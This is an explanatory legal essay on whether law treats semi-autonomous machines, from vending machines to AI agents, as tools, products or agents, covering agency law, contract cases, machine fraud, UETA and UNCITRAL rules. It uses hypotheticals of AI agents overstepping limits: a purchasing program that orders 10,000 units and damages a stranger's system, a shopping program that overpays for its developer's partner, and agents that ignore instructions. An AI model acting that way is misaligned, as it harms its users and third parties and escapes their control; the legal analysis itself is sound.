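# How law has classified semi-autonomous machines as tools or as agents

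## What does it mean in law to call a machine a tool or an agent?

A semi-autonomous machine carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include vending machines, automatic elevators, programs that trade shares, automated vehicles and AI systems. Such a machine can commit money or injure someone while nobody is watching it, and a court then has to decide whose act that was. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating what a machine or a person did as the act of someone else. Courts and legislatures have mostly handled it by classifying the machine as a tool, a product, a carrier or a driver. Some scholars would add "agent" or even "person". The classification affects who must perform a contract, who pays for an injury and what the injured party has to prove.

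Western legal systems start from two categories, things and persons (Ning and Ding, 2026, *Beyond Tools and Persons*). Things are objects of rights, so people can own, sell and lend them. Persons hold rights and owe duties. They include companies and governments as well as human beings, since these also own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. Under current law, an AI system is a thing. It is property, so it bears no duties and nobody can sue it (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*).

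The law can hold an owner liable for deals made by someone or something that is not a legal person. Roman law denied legal personhood to enslaved people, yet many ran businesses with a fund, the *peculium*, entrusted to them by their masters. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a creditor could recover the whole debt from the master if the master had ordered the deal, but only up to the fund's value if the deal was merely part of running the fund.

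### Agency and authority

When one person acts for another, agency law determines whether the act is attributed to that other person. In this sense, an agent is a person with power to bind another, the principal, by acting for them. The standard American statement of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of case law that judges consult although no legislature enacted it. Section 1.01, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), describes agency as a "fiduciary relationship", in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

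Agency requires both consent and control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). A woman sued a website operator for publishing an e-mail that accused her of possessing looted paintings, and she also sued the site's commercial sponsor. The sponsor had contributed $8,000 and presumably hoped to gain from it, but it had no right to control what the operator published. The judges therefore found no agency, and the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct.

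An agent's acts bind the principal only within the limits of the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes implied authority, since no principal can spell out everything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the employer stressed urgency and named no price. In a variant from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the employer sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the employer the extra $50.

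Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. DeMott gives two cases that mark its reach:

- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the company's agent hired singers on the ordinary terms of the music trade, with guaranteed pay. The company had privately authorized only fees that depended on each recital's revenue. The singers had no reason to suspect so unusual a restriction, and the court held the company to its agent's promise.
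- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man agreed by e-mail and telephone to buy scrap railcars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company whose domain name appeared in his e-mail address. It lost, because an address shows some association with a company and says nothing about authority to buy railcars.

### The program as an instrument

Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons. An agent needs little ability, and even a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor personally. A computer program cannot be an agent, however, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement therefore classes programs as instrumentalities of the persons who use them. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (principal drafter), compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.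 Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in an agency textbook, even for a program that serves as an intermediary between two parties.

The classification matters most when something goes wrong. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, DeMott sees the user as being in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was off on a "frolic" of the employee's own, but a user has no such defense for a program. American statutes that use the term "electronic agents" treat programs the same way, despite the name.

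The rule may not be permanent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points to the words "at present" in the comment and lists scholars who dispute it. But DeMott's reasoning depends on legal status, so under it a program does not become an agent by growing more capable; a legislature or a court would first have to make it a person, or drop the requirement that agents be persons.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. Desai and Riedl, drawing on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. A chess program meets this definition, which does not mention consent, a principal or the power to bind anyone. The term "AI agent" follows this usage. It means an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps toward a goal,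 and it implies no legal status.

The two meanings share a problem, since nobody can write complete instructions for a human assistant or a program. Agency law deals with the gaps through implied authority and the duty of loyalty, while engineers try to train models to act in line with their users' values. Riedl and Desai find that the engineers' approach mostly leaves out loyalty. In their example, a shopping program finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the buyer and could face a lawsuit, but no court can fine a program.

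### How judges have pictured robots

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, studied how American judges had distinguished between a person and an instrument. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) covers half a century of disputes through nine case studies. Calo writes in Slate that he and his research assistants reviewed hundreds of cases (*What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, 2016).

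Some of the cases concerned actual machines. In 1958 a customs court had to decide whether an imported "mechanical walking robot" was a doll, which would have meant a lower tariff. The court reasoned that a robot represents a human, while the toy represented only a robot. In 1987 a Maryland court considered whether the singing animatronic figures at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants were performing, because the state taxed food sold where there was a performance. The court held that they were not, since a pre-programmed machine has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous error. Two years later another court let a salvage company claim a shipwreck it had reached only with an unmanned submarine, treating the machine as an extension of the crew.

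A court can also treat a person as a tool. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a boy named John asked his date, Kathryn, to drive his father's Jeep, though she did not know how. He called out a turn, then changed his mind, and she crashed while trying to follow his directions. The father sued her and lost. The Missouri court described her as "the instrumentality by which John drove the car", so any negligence was John's because he was directing her.

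In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) infers from such opinions that judges seem to see a robot as a programmable machine with no discretion to depart from its designer's intentions. He accepts that this view was fairly accurate for the robots that had reached the courts, but he worries about systems that solve problems in ways their programmers never envisioned. He imagines a car, programmed to experiment with energy efficiency, that starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and kills its owner with carbon monoxide.

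The survey contains little direct evidence on how courts would treat such a machine, because few courts had encountered one by 2016. *Ferguson v. Bombardier Services Corp.* offers some indirect evidence. Calo considers the autopilot the more obvious cause of the plane crash in that case, but the court held the airline liable for loading the aircraft improperly and so avoided the question. Other scholars were less worried than Calo. Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016) quotes Meg Jones of Georgetown University, who was increasingly impressed by some judges' grasp of technical detail.

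### Fault, and liability without fault

Attribution settles whose act it was. It does not settle whether the act was wrongful, which depends on the rules of liability.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it doesn't cover every harm that a dangerous activity causes. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's minks into eating their young. The farmer lost because, although blasting is dangerous enough to attract strict liability, this was not the kind of harm that people expect from explosives.

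Lawyers disagree about how much foreseeability protects those who deploy unpredictable machines. Calo expected courts to struggle with harm outside a machine's usual work. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a defendant need foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. They think deployers (businesses that put AI systems to use) ought to know about that kind of harm from published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. Much then depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm, since "unauthorized action by software" is easier to foresee in 2026 than a death caused by a parked car recharging itself. Blycha and colleagues say it is still a live question whether deployers should face strict liability instead.

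Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by another person. Typically, an employer pays for what an employee did in the course of the job, even if the employer was blameless. The wrongdoer must be a person, so a court that regards a machine as a tool would not apply vicarious liability to the machine's actions. Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, and proof centers on the defect rather than the defendant's conduct.

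Mukherjee and Chang argue that these rules assume either a simple tool in someone's hands or an independent person who can be held liable, and that modern AI systems are neither. The table shows what each label would mean for a machine.

| Label | Who is party to the contract | Who pays for an injury | What the injured party must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | The user | Usually the user's own carelessness, and a foreseeable kind of harm |
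| Product | Ordinary contract law decides | The maker or seller | A defect that caused the harm |
| Legal role, such as driver, carrier or electronic agent | For an electronic agent, the person using it | Whoever the law makes responsible for the role | Breach of the duties attached to the role |
| Agent | The principal, within actual or apparent authority | The agent; also the principal, if the agent is an employee doing the job | A wrong by the agent and, against an employer, its connection with the job |
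| Legal person | The machine, if it contracts for itself | The machine, from its own assets | The same as against any other person |

The labels can overlap. One program may be its user's tool and its maker's product at the same time.

### A purchasing program that buys too much

Suppose a company instructs a purchasing program, built by a separate developer, to buy 100 units of a component. The program orders 10,000. While searching for suppliers, it also damages the computer system of a business that has never dealt with the company.

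If the program is a tool, the order is the company's own, much as if a manager had typed two zeros too many. The seller never saw the instruction to buy 100, so it can ordinarily insist on the sale of 10,000. The company's best defense is the contract rule on mistakes, which may release a buyer when the seller knew or should have known that the figure was an error. The stranger has a harder case than the seller, because even though the program's conduct counts as the company's, the stranger must still show that the company was careless, perhaps because it gave the program access it did not need or ignored earlier trouble. If the company took reasonable care, the stranger normally bears the loss.

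Treating the program as a product adds the developer as a possible defendant but doesn't affect the sale. According to FindLaw's summary, American product liability law covers damage to property other than the defective product itself, which would include the stranger's computer system. The company's bill for 9,900 unwanted units is a purely economic loss, which it would have to try to recover under its contract with the developer. The stranger's claim faces two difficulties. The Restatement on product liability uses the term "tangible personal property", which is an awkward description of software. The program may also have had no defect, if it overbought because the company described the task badly.

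A statutory role helps only with the matters the statute covers. An electronic-agent statute would confirm that an order no employee reviewed can bind the company, but it would not determine who pays for the stranger's system.

If a court accepted the agent label, the result on the contract would change. An order for 10,000 units lies outside the program's actual authority, so the seller would have to establish apparent authority. The seller might succeed if the company had routinely honored orders of that size, since it would then resemble the singers in *Kidd*. If its only evidence of authority were the company's name on the order, it would look more like the railcar seller in *CSX*. Agency law thus gives the company a defense that it lacks when the program is a tool. A human agent who overspends may owe the principal the excess, and one who claims authority without having it may have to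 compensate the seller, but the program owns nothing and could not pay either of them.

The stranger could be better off if the law classed the program as an agent. If a court treated the program like an employee, the company would pay for a wrong the program committed in the course of buying, even if the company had been careful. The court would first need a standard for judging whether a program had behaved carelessly. The company could also argue that damaging a stranger's computers was no part of the program's job, a "frolic" defense that is unavailable if the program is a tool.

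If the program were a legal person buying on its own account, the seller and the stranger would have claims against it. Their chances of payment would depend on whether anyone had given it assets or insurance. Ning and Ding report the objection that personhood would permit "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid responsibility by having a machine act for them. A company could give its purchasing program only enough money for 100 units, and the seller and the stranger would have to divide that sum.

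## Who makes the contract when a customer deals with a vending machine?

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal of definite terms that becomes binding once the other side accepts it by agreeing, in words or by conduct. A shop that displays goods is usually only inviting customers to make offers, which it can turn down. These distinctions determine the point after which neither side can back out or add new terms.

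The rules of offer and acceptance are hard to apply to a vending machine. The buyer is present and chooses something, but nobody on the seller's side knows that this buyer exists. The machine cannot agree to the sale as the seller's agent, since an agent has to be a person. Any contract must therefore be between the customer and the owner, and the owner must have agreed to it either in advance or through the machine's operation.

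### A parking ticket that came too late

*Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, concerned a car park where a machine controlled the entrance. Francis Thornton parked there in 1964. When he came back, he paid at the office and was then severely injured in an accident while loading the trunk of his car. The trial judge found Thornton and the company equally at fault and awarded him £3,637 6s. 11d.

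The company accepted its share of the blame but relied on small print on the ticket, which referred to conditions "displayed on the premises". Those conditions hung on a pillar opposite the ticket machine and in the payment office. A few words in a long clause about damage to cars excluded liability for injury to the customer, so Thornton would recover nothing if that clause was part of the contract.

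Older cases about railway and steamship tickets seemed to help the company. When a clerk handed over a ticket, courts treated it as the company's offer, and a passenger who kept it without objecting accepted the printed terms. In theory, the passenger could read them, refuse the ticket and ask for a refund. Lord Denning called this a fiction even for railways, because anyone who stopped to read would have missed the train. He saw no opportunity to refuse with an automatic machine, because the customer could not get the money back by protesting to it.

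Denning therefore held that the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, on the terms of any notice on or near it. The customer accepts by putting money in the slot. He applied this to the car park as follows:

1. The notice at the entrance was the offer. It listed the charges and warned that cars were parked "at owner's risk", which Denning read as covering damage to the car only.
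2. Thornton accepted by driving up to the entrance, where the movement of his car turned the light from red to green. The contract was then complete.
3. The machine pushed out the ticket. It came too late to change the terms and served only as a receipt.

The rule about coins does not quite fit Thornton, who paid on his way out, so Denning had to treat the movement of the car as the acceptance. The other two judges agreed that Thornton should win but declined to say exactly when the contract was made. Lord Justice Megaw thought the company had failed to draw fair attention in time to this unusual condition, which removed a right that Thornton had by statute. Customers could hardly leave their cars blocking the entrance while they looked for notices. Sir Gordon Willmer stressed that in every earlier ticket case cited to the court a person had handed over the ticket, whereas a driver who set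 this machine in motion could not undo it. He advised operators to post a prominent notice at the entrance. Only Denning relied on this account of offer and acceptance, but all three judges refused to let the company impose the condition after the driver was committed.

Denning also considered the possibility that the machine was "a booking clerk in disguise". That is close to calling it an agent, and the older ticket cases would then apply. The company would have had to give reasonable notice of the exclusion, and its own lawyer admitted that it had not. For a clause this harsh, Denning wanted a notice as startling as red ink with a red hand pointing to it. Thornton won on either view, but the contract would form at a different time, because a clerk can take a ticket back and so the ticket can still be an offer.

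Courts have been more willing to enforce terms on a sign at the entrance. Estates Gazette's *ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* reports a later dispute over a retail car park in Chelmsford, where prominent signs at the entrance and inside set out the terms. Parking was free for two hours, and drivers who stayed longer owed £85. A driver challenged the charge as a penalty and as an unfair consumer term, and lost his appeal.

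### The German standing offer

German lawyers commonly reach a similar result but state its limits more openly. By setting up a vending machine, the owner makes an offer to anyone who comes along (*ad incertas personas*). The offer stands only while the machine is stocked and working, and a customer can accept it only by inserting the right coin.

If a customer pays for a chocolate bar and the compartment is empty, no contract arises on the German analysis, because the offer ended when the last bar was sold. The owner has to return the money but does not owe damages for failing to deliver. Taken literally, Denning's rule would make inserting the coin an acceptance and the empty compartment a breach of contract. An English court could avoid that result by finding that the owner of an empty machine no longer holds it out as ready.

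Some German lawyers prefer to treat the machine as an invitation to make an offer. The customer makes the offer by inserting a coin, and the owner accepts when the machine releases the goods. This also protects the owner of an empty machine, since there is no acceptance without delivery. But it requires a court to treat a mechanical movement as the owner's declaration, even though the owner doesn't know about it when it happens. Treating the machine as a standing offer avoids this difficulty because the owner makes the offer personally when setting up the machine.

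### The insurance policy that a computer revived

Sometimes it is the owner who objects to what the machine has done. That was the insurer's position in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). The events ran as follows:

- **August 24, 1969:** Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed because he had not paid the premium.
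- **October 4, about 12:45 a.m.:** He had an accident in which a pedestrian died.
- **Later that day:** He mailed a check for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent in Kansas, and told Dame about the accident. Dame collected the letter at about 1 p.m. and forwarded the check to the regional office. He did not mention the accident or the time at which he had received the payment.
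- **October 6:** Dame told the area claims adjuster, who informed the claims superintendent. The superintendent warned the division that processed policies that there was a question about Bockhorst's coverage.
- **October 10:** State Farm mailed a notice, issued automatically by its computer, that reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4. That was some 44 minutes before the accident.
- **November 18:** State Farm told Bockhorst that his coverage had begun only when Dame received the payment.

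State Farm asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing, arguing first that a policy is void if the customer already knows of the loss. The judges replied that the precedents concerned customers who had fraudulently concealed a loss. Bockhorst had concealed nothing, and an insurer may choose to cover an accident that it knows has happened.

The question was then whether State Farm had made that choice. Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm said that its policy division had learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and could not be removed. It argued that the reinstatement therefore resulted from the "inexorable processes of a computer" and that nobody had intended it.

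The judges rejected this on two grounds. First, the adjuster and the superintendent knew the facts four days before the notice went out, and a company cannot avoid knowledge by keeping it in a different department. Second, the reinstatement was avoidable. State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had reported the accident. If he had noted the time of payment, the policy would have restarted from then. The judges wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and did not accept the computer as an excuse for these human mistakes.

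The decision does not make every computer error binding, because this argument for waiver would have failed if nobody at State Farm had known about the accident. The judges combined the employees' knowledge with the computer's act and treated the result as an intentional choice by the company, although apparently no employee had decided to pay for the accident. Decades later, courts faced the related problem of whose knowledge counted when trading programs dealt at mistaken prices.

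### Why nobody can deceive a machine

Treating the computer as a tool helped Bockhorst, but in criminal law the same approach helped people who cheated machines. Fraud offenses traditionally required the offender to deceive someone. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false", and a machine does not believe anything. Contract law can attribute a machine's output to its owner, but an owner who is unaware of a transaction has no false belief about it.

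*Davies v Flackett* (1973) is an authority for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind, with the reservation that the position might differ under the Theft Acts. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, found little direct authority for the rule but treated it as apparently settled in its 1999 consultation paper, *Legislating the Criminal Code*. The paper mentions a trial judge's 1972 ruling that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception.

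The rule that only a human being can be deceived mattered little when the machine sold goods. A person who got a chocolate bar with a false coin took someone else's property, and the law of theft treated this like breaking the machine open. But nobody could steal a service under English law. A person who ran a launderette's washing machine on a false coin did not commit the offense of obtaining services by deception, since no human being was involved. Prosecutors might instead have used lesser-known offenses, such as dishonestly using electricity.

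Human sellers could cause a similar difficulty. In *Lambie*, a customer who had exceeded her credit limit paid by card, and the store manager testified that she did not care about the state of the customer's account. The bank had guaranteed payment, so she had no reason to. The House of Lords still upheld the customer's conviction, because an honest manager would have refused the card if she had known the truth. The Law Commission called this "constructive deception" and disliked it because it attributed to the manager a belief she did not hold, an objection that applied at least as strongly to a machine.

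Parliament had already dealt with some cases individually. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, for example, covers inducing a machine to respond to a false document as if it were genuine. When the Law Commission consulted businesses in 1993, it found no existing or planned system that made a new offense necessary. The growth of the internet changed its view. It also saw that a law against giving machines false information would be too narrow. A person can get a free arcade game by entering false data or by using a screwdriver, and the Commission saw no reason to punish only the first method. It preferred an offense modeled on theft, which would cover taking a service without permission. In its 2002 report, the Commission warned that the gap would become "increasingly indefensible" as more businesses dealt with customers through websites and automated call centers.

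### How legislatures closed the gap

The UK government accepted the criticism. Its statement in Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary proceedings, gave the example of someone who enters false details to use a paid internet service. The Fraud Act 2006 then dealt with machines in two ways.

Section 2 of the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) makes it an offense to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement, because the offense depends on what the defendant states and intends. Under section 2(5), a defendant can make the statement to a machine by entering it into equipment that handles communications, "with or without human intervention". The Act's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a card payment terminal. According to the notes, the Law Commission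 had thought such a provision unnecessary, although it was unclear whether a person could make a representation to a machine. The government included it anyway and worded it broadly enough to cover a false statement sent by post that no one reads.

Section 11 covers anyone who dishonestly obtains a service intending not to pay for it. It does not require deception, so it applies both to a person who uses a false coin in a washing machine and to one who climbs a wall to watch a football match.

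German law keeps the traditional offense of fraud for human victims and has separate offenses for machines. Section 263a of the Criminal Code, on computer fraud, follows ordinary fraud but does not require deception or error. The University of Tübingen's *Computerbetrug, § 263a StGB* (2024) explains that only people can be in error, so the offender must instead have influenced the result of data processing. Section 265a covers obtaining certain services without paying, including those of a machine. Heinrich's *Erschleichen von Leistungen, § 265a StGB* (2025) lists jukeboxes, washing machines and photo booths as examples. The prevailing view excludes machines that dispense goods, because taking the goods is already theft. A parking-ticket dispenser counts as a goods machine, since the ticket embodies the right to park. The payment machine in a parking garage also falls outside the section,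 because it only collects money and does not itself provide the service.

A teaching script from TU Dresden shows why Germany needed both sections. A grandson borrows his grandmother's bank card, withdraws €200 with a PIN he knows, and puts the card back. He has not stolen the card, because he meant to return it, or the cash, because he did not break anyone's possession of it. Section 265a does not apply, because a cash machine is not a service machine in the relevant sense and he operated it normally. Section 263a applies because he used data without authority.

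An English judge reached a similar point in civil law in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). A company ran a scheme that gave airline pilots a discount on new cars. It placed 217 orders, of which only three came from members of the pilots' association. An employee at a dealer typed in the discount code, and nobody at Renault considered whether the buyers qualified. Cyb3rcrim3's *Defrauding a machine* (2007) quotes the judge's conclusion that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, if the claimant set the machine up to process the false information differently from correct information. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that Renault won this argument but lost the case because it had profited from the extra sales.

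### Responses fixed in advance

Like the *Renault* test, the contract cases assume that the owner decided beforehand how the machine would respond to each kind of input. The owner of a vending machine chooses the stock, sets the prices and decides which coins the machine accepts. A customer can pick from these options but cannot negotiate a new one. A court can therefore find the owner's consent in how the owner set up the machine, even if the owner never learns of the sale.

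An owner can decide in advance how a machine will respond without foreseeing the consequences. If the owner mistakenly sets a price of 15 cents instead of $1.50, the machine will sell at 15 cents, and the customer can cite the owner's setting. Similarly, State Farm had not planned to insure an accident that had already happened, but its computer followed the company's instructions for processing a premium when nobody had entered the time of payment.

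It is harder to treat the owner's settings as consent when a program works out the terms itself. If the program negotiates a price with a buyer, the owner has chosen to let it negotiate but has not chosen that price. When both sides use such programs, the contract may be made before any person has seen its terms. Legislatures began writing rules for this situation in the 1990s.

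## What did lawmakers mean by an "electronic agent"?

In the 1990s, many large companies let their computers order from each other through electronic data interchange. When a car maker's stock of a part fell below a set level, its computer sent an order, and the supplier's computer confirmed it and arranged the shipment. Nobody at either company had to read the messages. Lawyers were unsure whether the result was a contract, because many statutes required signed documents and contract law was based on two parties intending to agree.

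The main American response was the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for each state to enact if it chose. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has enacted it. The Conference wanted to remove obstacles to electronic trade and otherwise leave contract law as it was. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

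### A tool with an agent's name

Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated ..." to start an action or respond to one, without an individual reviewing it. The definition covers the car maker's ordering system and a website that sells books. It does not require intelligence, so it arguably covers a vending machine with electronic controls as well as an AI system that shops for its user.

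The drafters used the word "agent" without applying the law of agency. Their official comment, which guides courts but is not part of the enacted text, classes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. That person is generally responsible for the results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". The program needs no authority and owes no loyalty, and its consent is irrelevant.

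In the same comment, the drafters assumed that a program stays within its preset instructions, but they thought programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), by the British legal scholars Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, which discusses computers that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They wrote that courts could interpret the definition "accordingly" if such programs appeared.

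A court could read that in two ways. It might hold that a learning program is still an electronic agent, so its deals are still valid, or that the program is no longer a mere tool, so its user is no longer responsible for everything it does. The first reading fits the Act better. Elsewhere in the comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws asks courts to apply the Act to unforeseen technologies in order to validate transactions. The second reading would overturn the Act's basic rule on responsibility based on one ambiguous sentence.

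### Whose order it was

Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comment gives three examples of a purchase order that a company could not disown:

- A person types their own name on an e-mailed order.
- An employee with authority types the person's name.
- The person's computer, programmed to reorder stock within particular parameters, issues an order bearing the person's name.

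The second order binds the person through agency law, and the third does so because the computer is a tool. The drafters conceded that the rule might look obvious, but they included it so that nobody could attribute an order to the machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine".

That phrase causes trouble when one company programs the machine and someone else operates it. A comment to section 14 has the same problem because it locates the intention needed for a contract in "the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that the developer of a shopping program may want it to favor a partner's store, while the user wants the best price. The Act's prefatory note resolves the question in the seller's favor by providing that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine". The seller can therefore hold the user to the contract and leave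 the user to pursue the developer.

A person can still deny having placed the order. Section 9 allows any kind of evidence on that point, including the security checks both sides used, which may help a court decide whether the order came from the company or a hacker.

### Contracts that nobody read

Section 14 covers the car maker and its supplier. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and an individual can also form one if the individual freely does something that they know, or have reason to know, will cause the program to complete the deal. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* keeps this wording almost unchanged. The Arizona State Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* says instead that "the parties may form a contract" through their programs, which makes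 it clearer that the programs are not parties themselves.

Section 14 removes only one objection to a contract, that no human intended the particular deal when it was made. A party can still raise any other defense that contract law allows. The section also goes further than the vending machine cases, in which the owner had chosen the price, because it can bind a user to a price that two programs worked out between them.

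### Which mistakes a person can undo

Section 10 covers errors. Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets and the seller receives an order for 1,000. The buyer may have typed the wrong number, or the buyer's computer may have altered it. The Act has three rules:

1. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure to catch errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid an order containing an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other.
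2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the result if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must give notice promptly, return or destroy what arrived as the other side instructs, and have taken no benefit from it.
3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and the general law apply, including the law of mistake.

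The parties cannot exclude the second or third rule by agreement. But a seller can avoid the second by adding a screen that displays the order for the customer to confirm. The drafters intended this because they wanted to encourage such safeguards.

The second rule protects people from their own mistakes, and the comment expressly excludes errors by the program, which it calls system errors. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis of AI shopping programs by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests that users may be able to avoid being bound by purchases made by these programs whenever they had no chance to correct an error. This broader reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires the individual to have made the error while dealing with someone else's program, whereas a shopper who uses an AI agent to buy from an independent store is using their own tool. The reading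 is stronger if the company that supplies the shopping program is also the seller, because a customer who mistypes an instruction is then dealing with the seller's program.

### The federal condition

Congress passed its own statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. The Act provides no test for attribution, so a court has to find one in other law.

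The condition has had limited importance in most states, because a state that enacts UETA can generally displace the federal rules. New York's electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer expects that a New York court might apply E-SIGN or borrow from UETA and its comments. If the court followed the Restatement, which treats programs as instrumentalities, it would attribute almost everything a program did to its user. If it borrowed from agency law instead, it could decline to attribute actions that went beyond the user's instructions. The federal wording leaves more room for that holding than UETA's does.

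### The international rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted a treaty on electronic contracting that was adopted in 2005. The *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) uses the term "automated message system" instead of "agent". Under Article 12, a contract made by such a system is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. The explanatory note says that a computer cannot hold rights or duties, and that its messages originate from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates.

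Unlike Lord Denning's judgment in the parking case, Article 11 presumes that a website open to all customers only invites offers, even if it takes orders automatically, unless the seller clearly indicates an intention to be bound. The customer's order is therefore normally the offer, and a seller who has run out of stock can decline it.

Article 14 resembles UETA's rule on individual errors. A person who enters wrong data into another party's system and has no opportunity to correct it can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. UNCITRAL explained that ordinary mistake law was not enough because, in some countries, a mistaken party must prove that the other side knew or ought to have known of the mistake, which is almost impossible if the other side is a machine.

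The same difficulty arises when a program makes the mistake, but Article 14 covers only natural persons. UNCITRAL considered whether a business should escape responsibility for messages from its own system that it could not reasonably have anticipated. The answer might depend on how much control the business had over the software. The drafters thought it was too early for a uniform rule and left the matter to national courts.

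They returned to it nearly two decades later with the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that may produce different outputs from the same input. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", which might imply that a system has a will of its own. Their guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", much as the American drafters had done 25 years earlier.

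Article 7 attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This improves on UETA's "programing and use" by allowing for the possibility that someone outside the contract may run the system. The user cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

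Article 8 then offers some relief, although each country can choose whether to enact it. The other party cannot rely on an action by an automated system if both of the following are true:

- The user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Some participants in the drafting considered the article unnecessary because contract law already deals with mistakes, while others thought some countries would find it useful. The article applies to faulty programming, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

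The first condition could be difficult for users of AI agents to meet. It is well known that these systems sometimes ignore instructions, so a seller could argue that no particular failure is unexpected. The guide records a view that favors the user, under which an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had they known it would happen.

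### Why should a program's deal bind its user?

The statutes establish that a program can bind its user, but they do not fully explain why. The reason matters when a program does something its user did not want. Scholars offered several explanations when the statutes were new, but each has a weakness.

The simplest view is that a program is a means of communication, like a telephone, so everything it sends is the user's own message and contract law needs no new concepts. But a telephone transmits words that someone has chosen. If a program negotiates a price by itself, the court has to pretend that the user made an offer they had never heard of.

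Allen and Widdison also considered relaxing the requirement of intention, so that a user's general intention to be bound by the program's agreements would be enough, even if the user did not intend each one. UETA's comment on "programing and use" comes close to this. The approach works well for routine orders, but if a court applied it to everything a program does, it would bind users to agreements they had shown they did not want, such as a purchase above a spending limit they had set.

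In *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), Anthony Bellia approached the problem through general theories of why contracts bind. One theory, based on reliance, holds that a person who leads others to expect a deal should not be able to disappoint them. This explains why a seller who ships goods deserves protection, even if the buyer never saw the order. The theory is less convincing at the moment of contracting if both sides use programs, because nobody has read or relied on anything yet.

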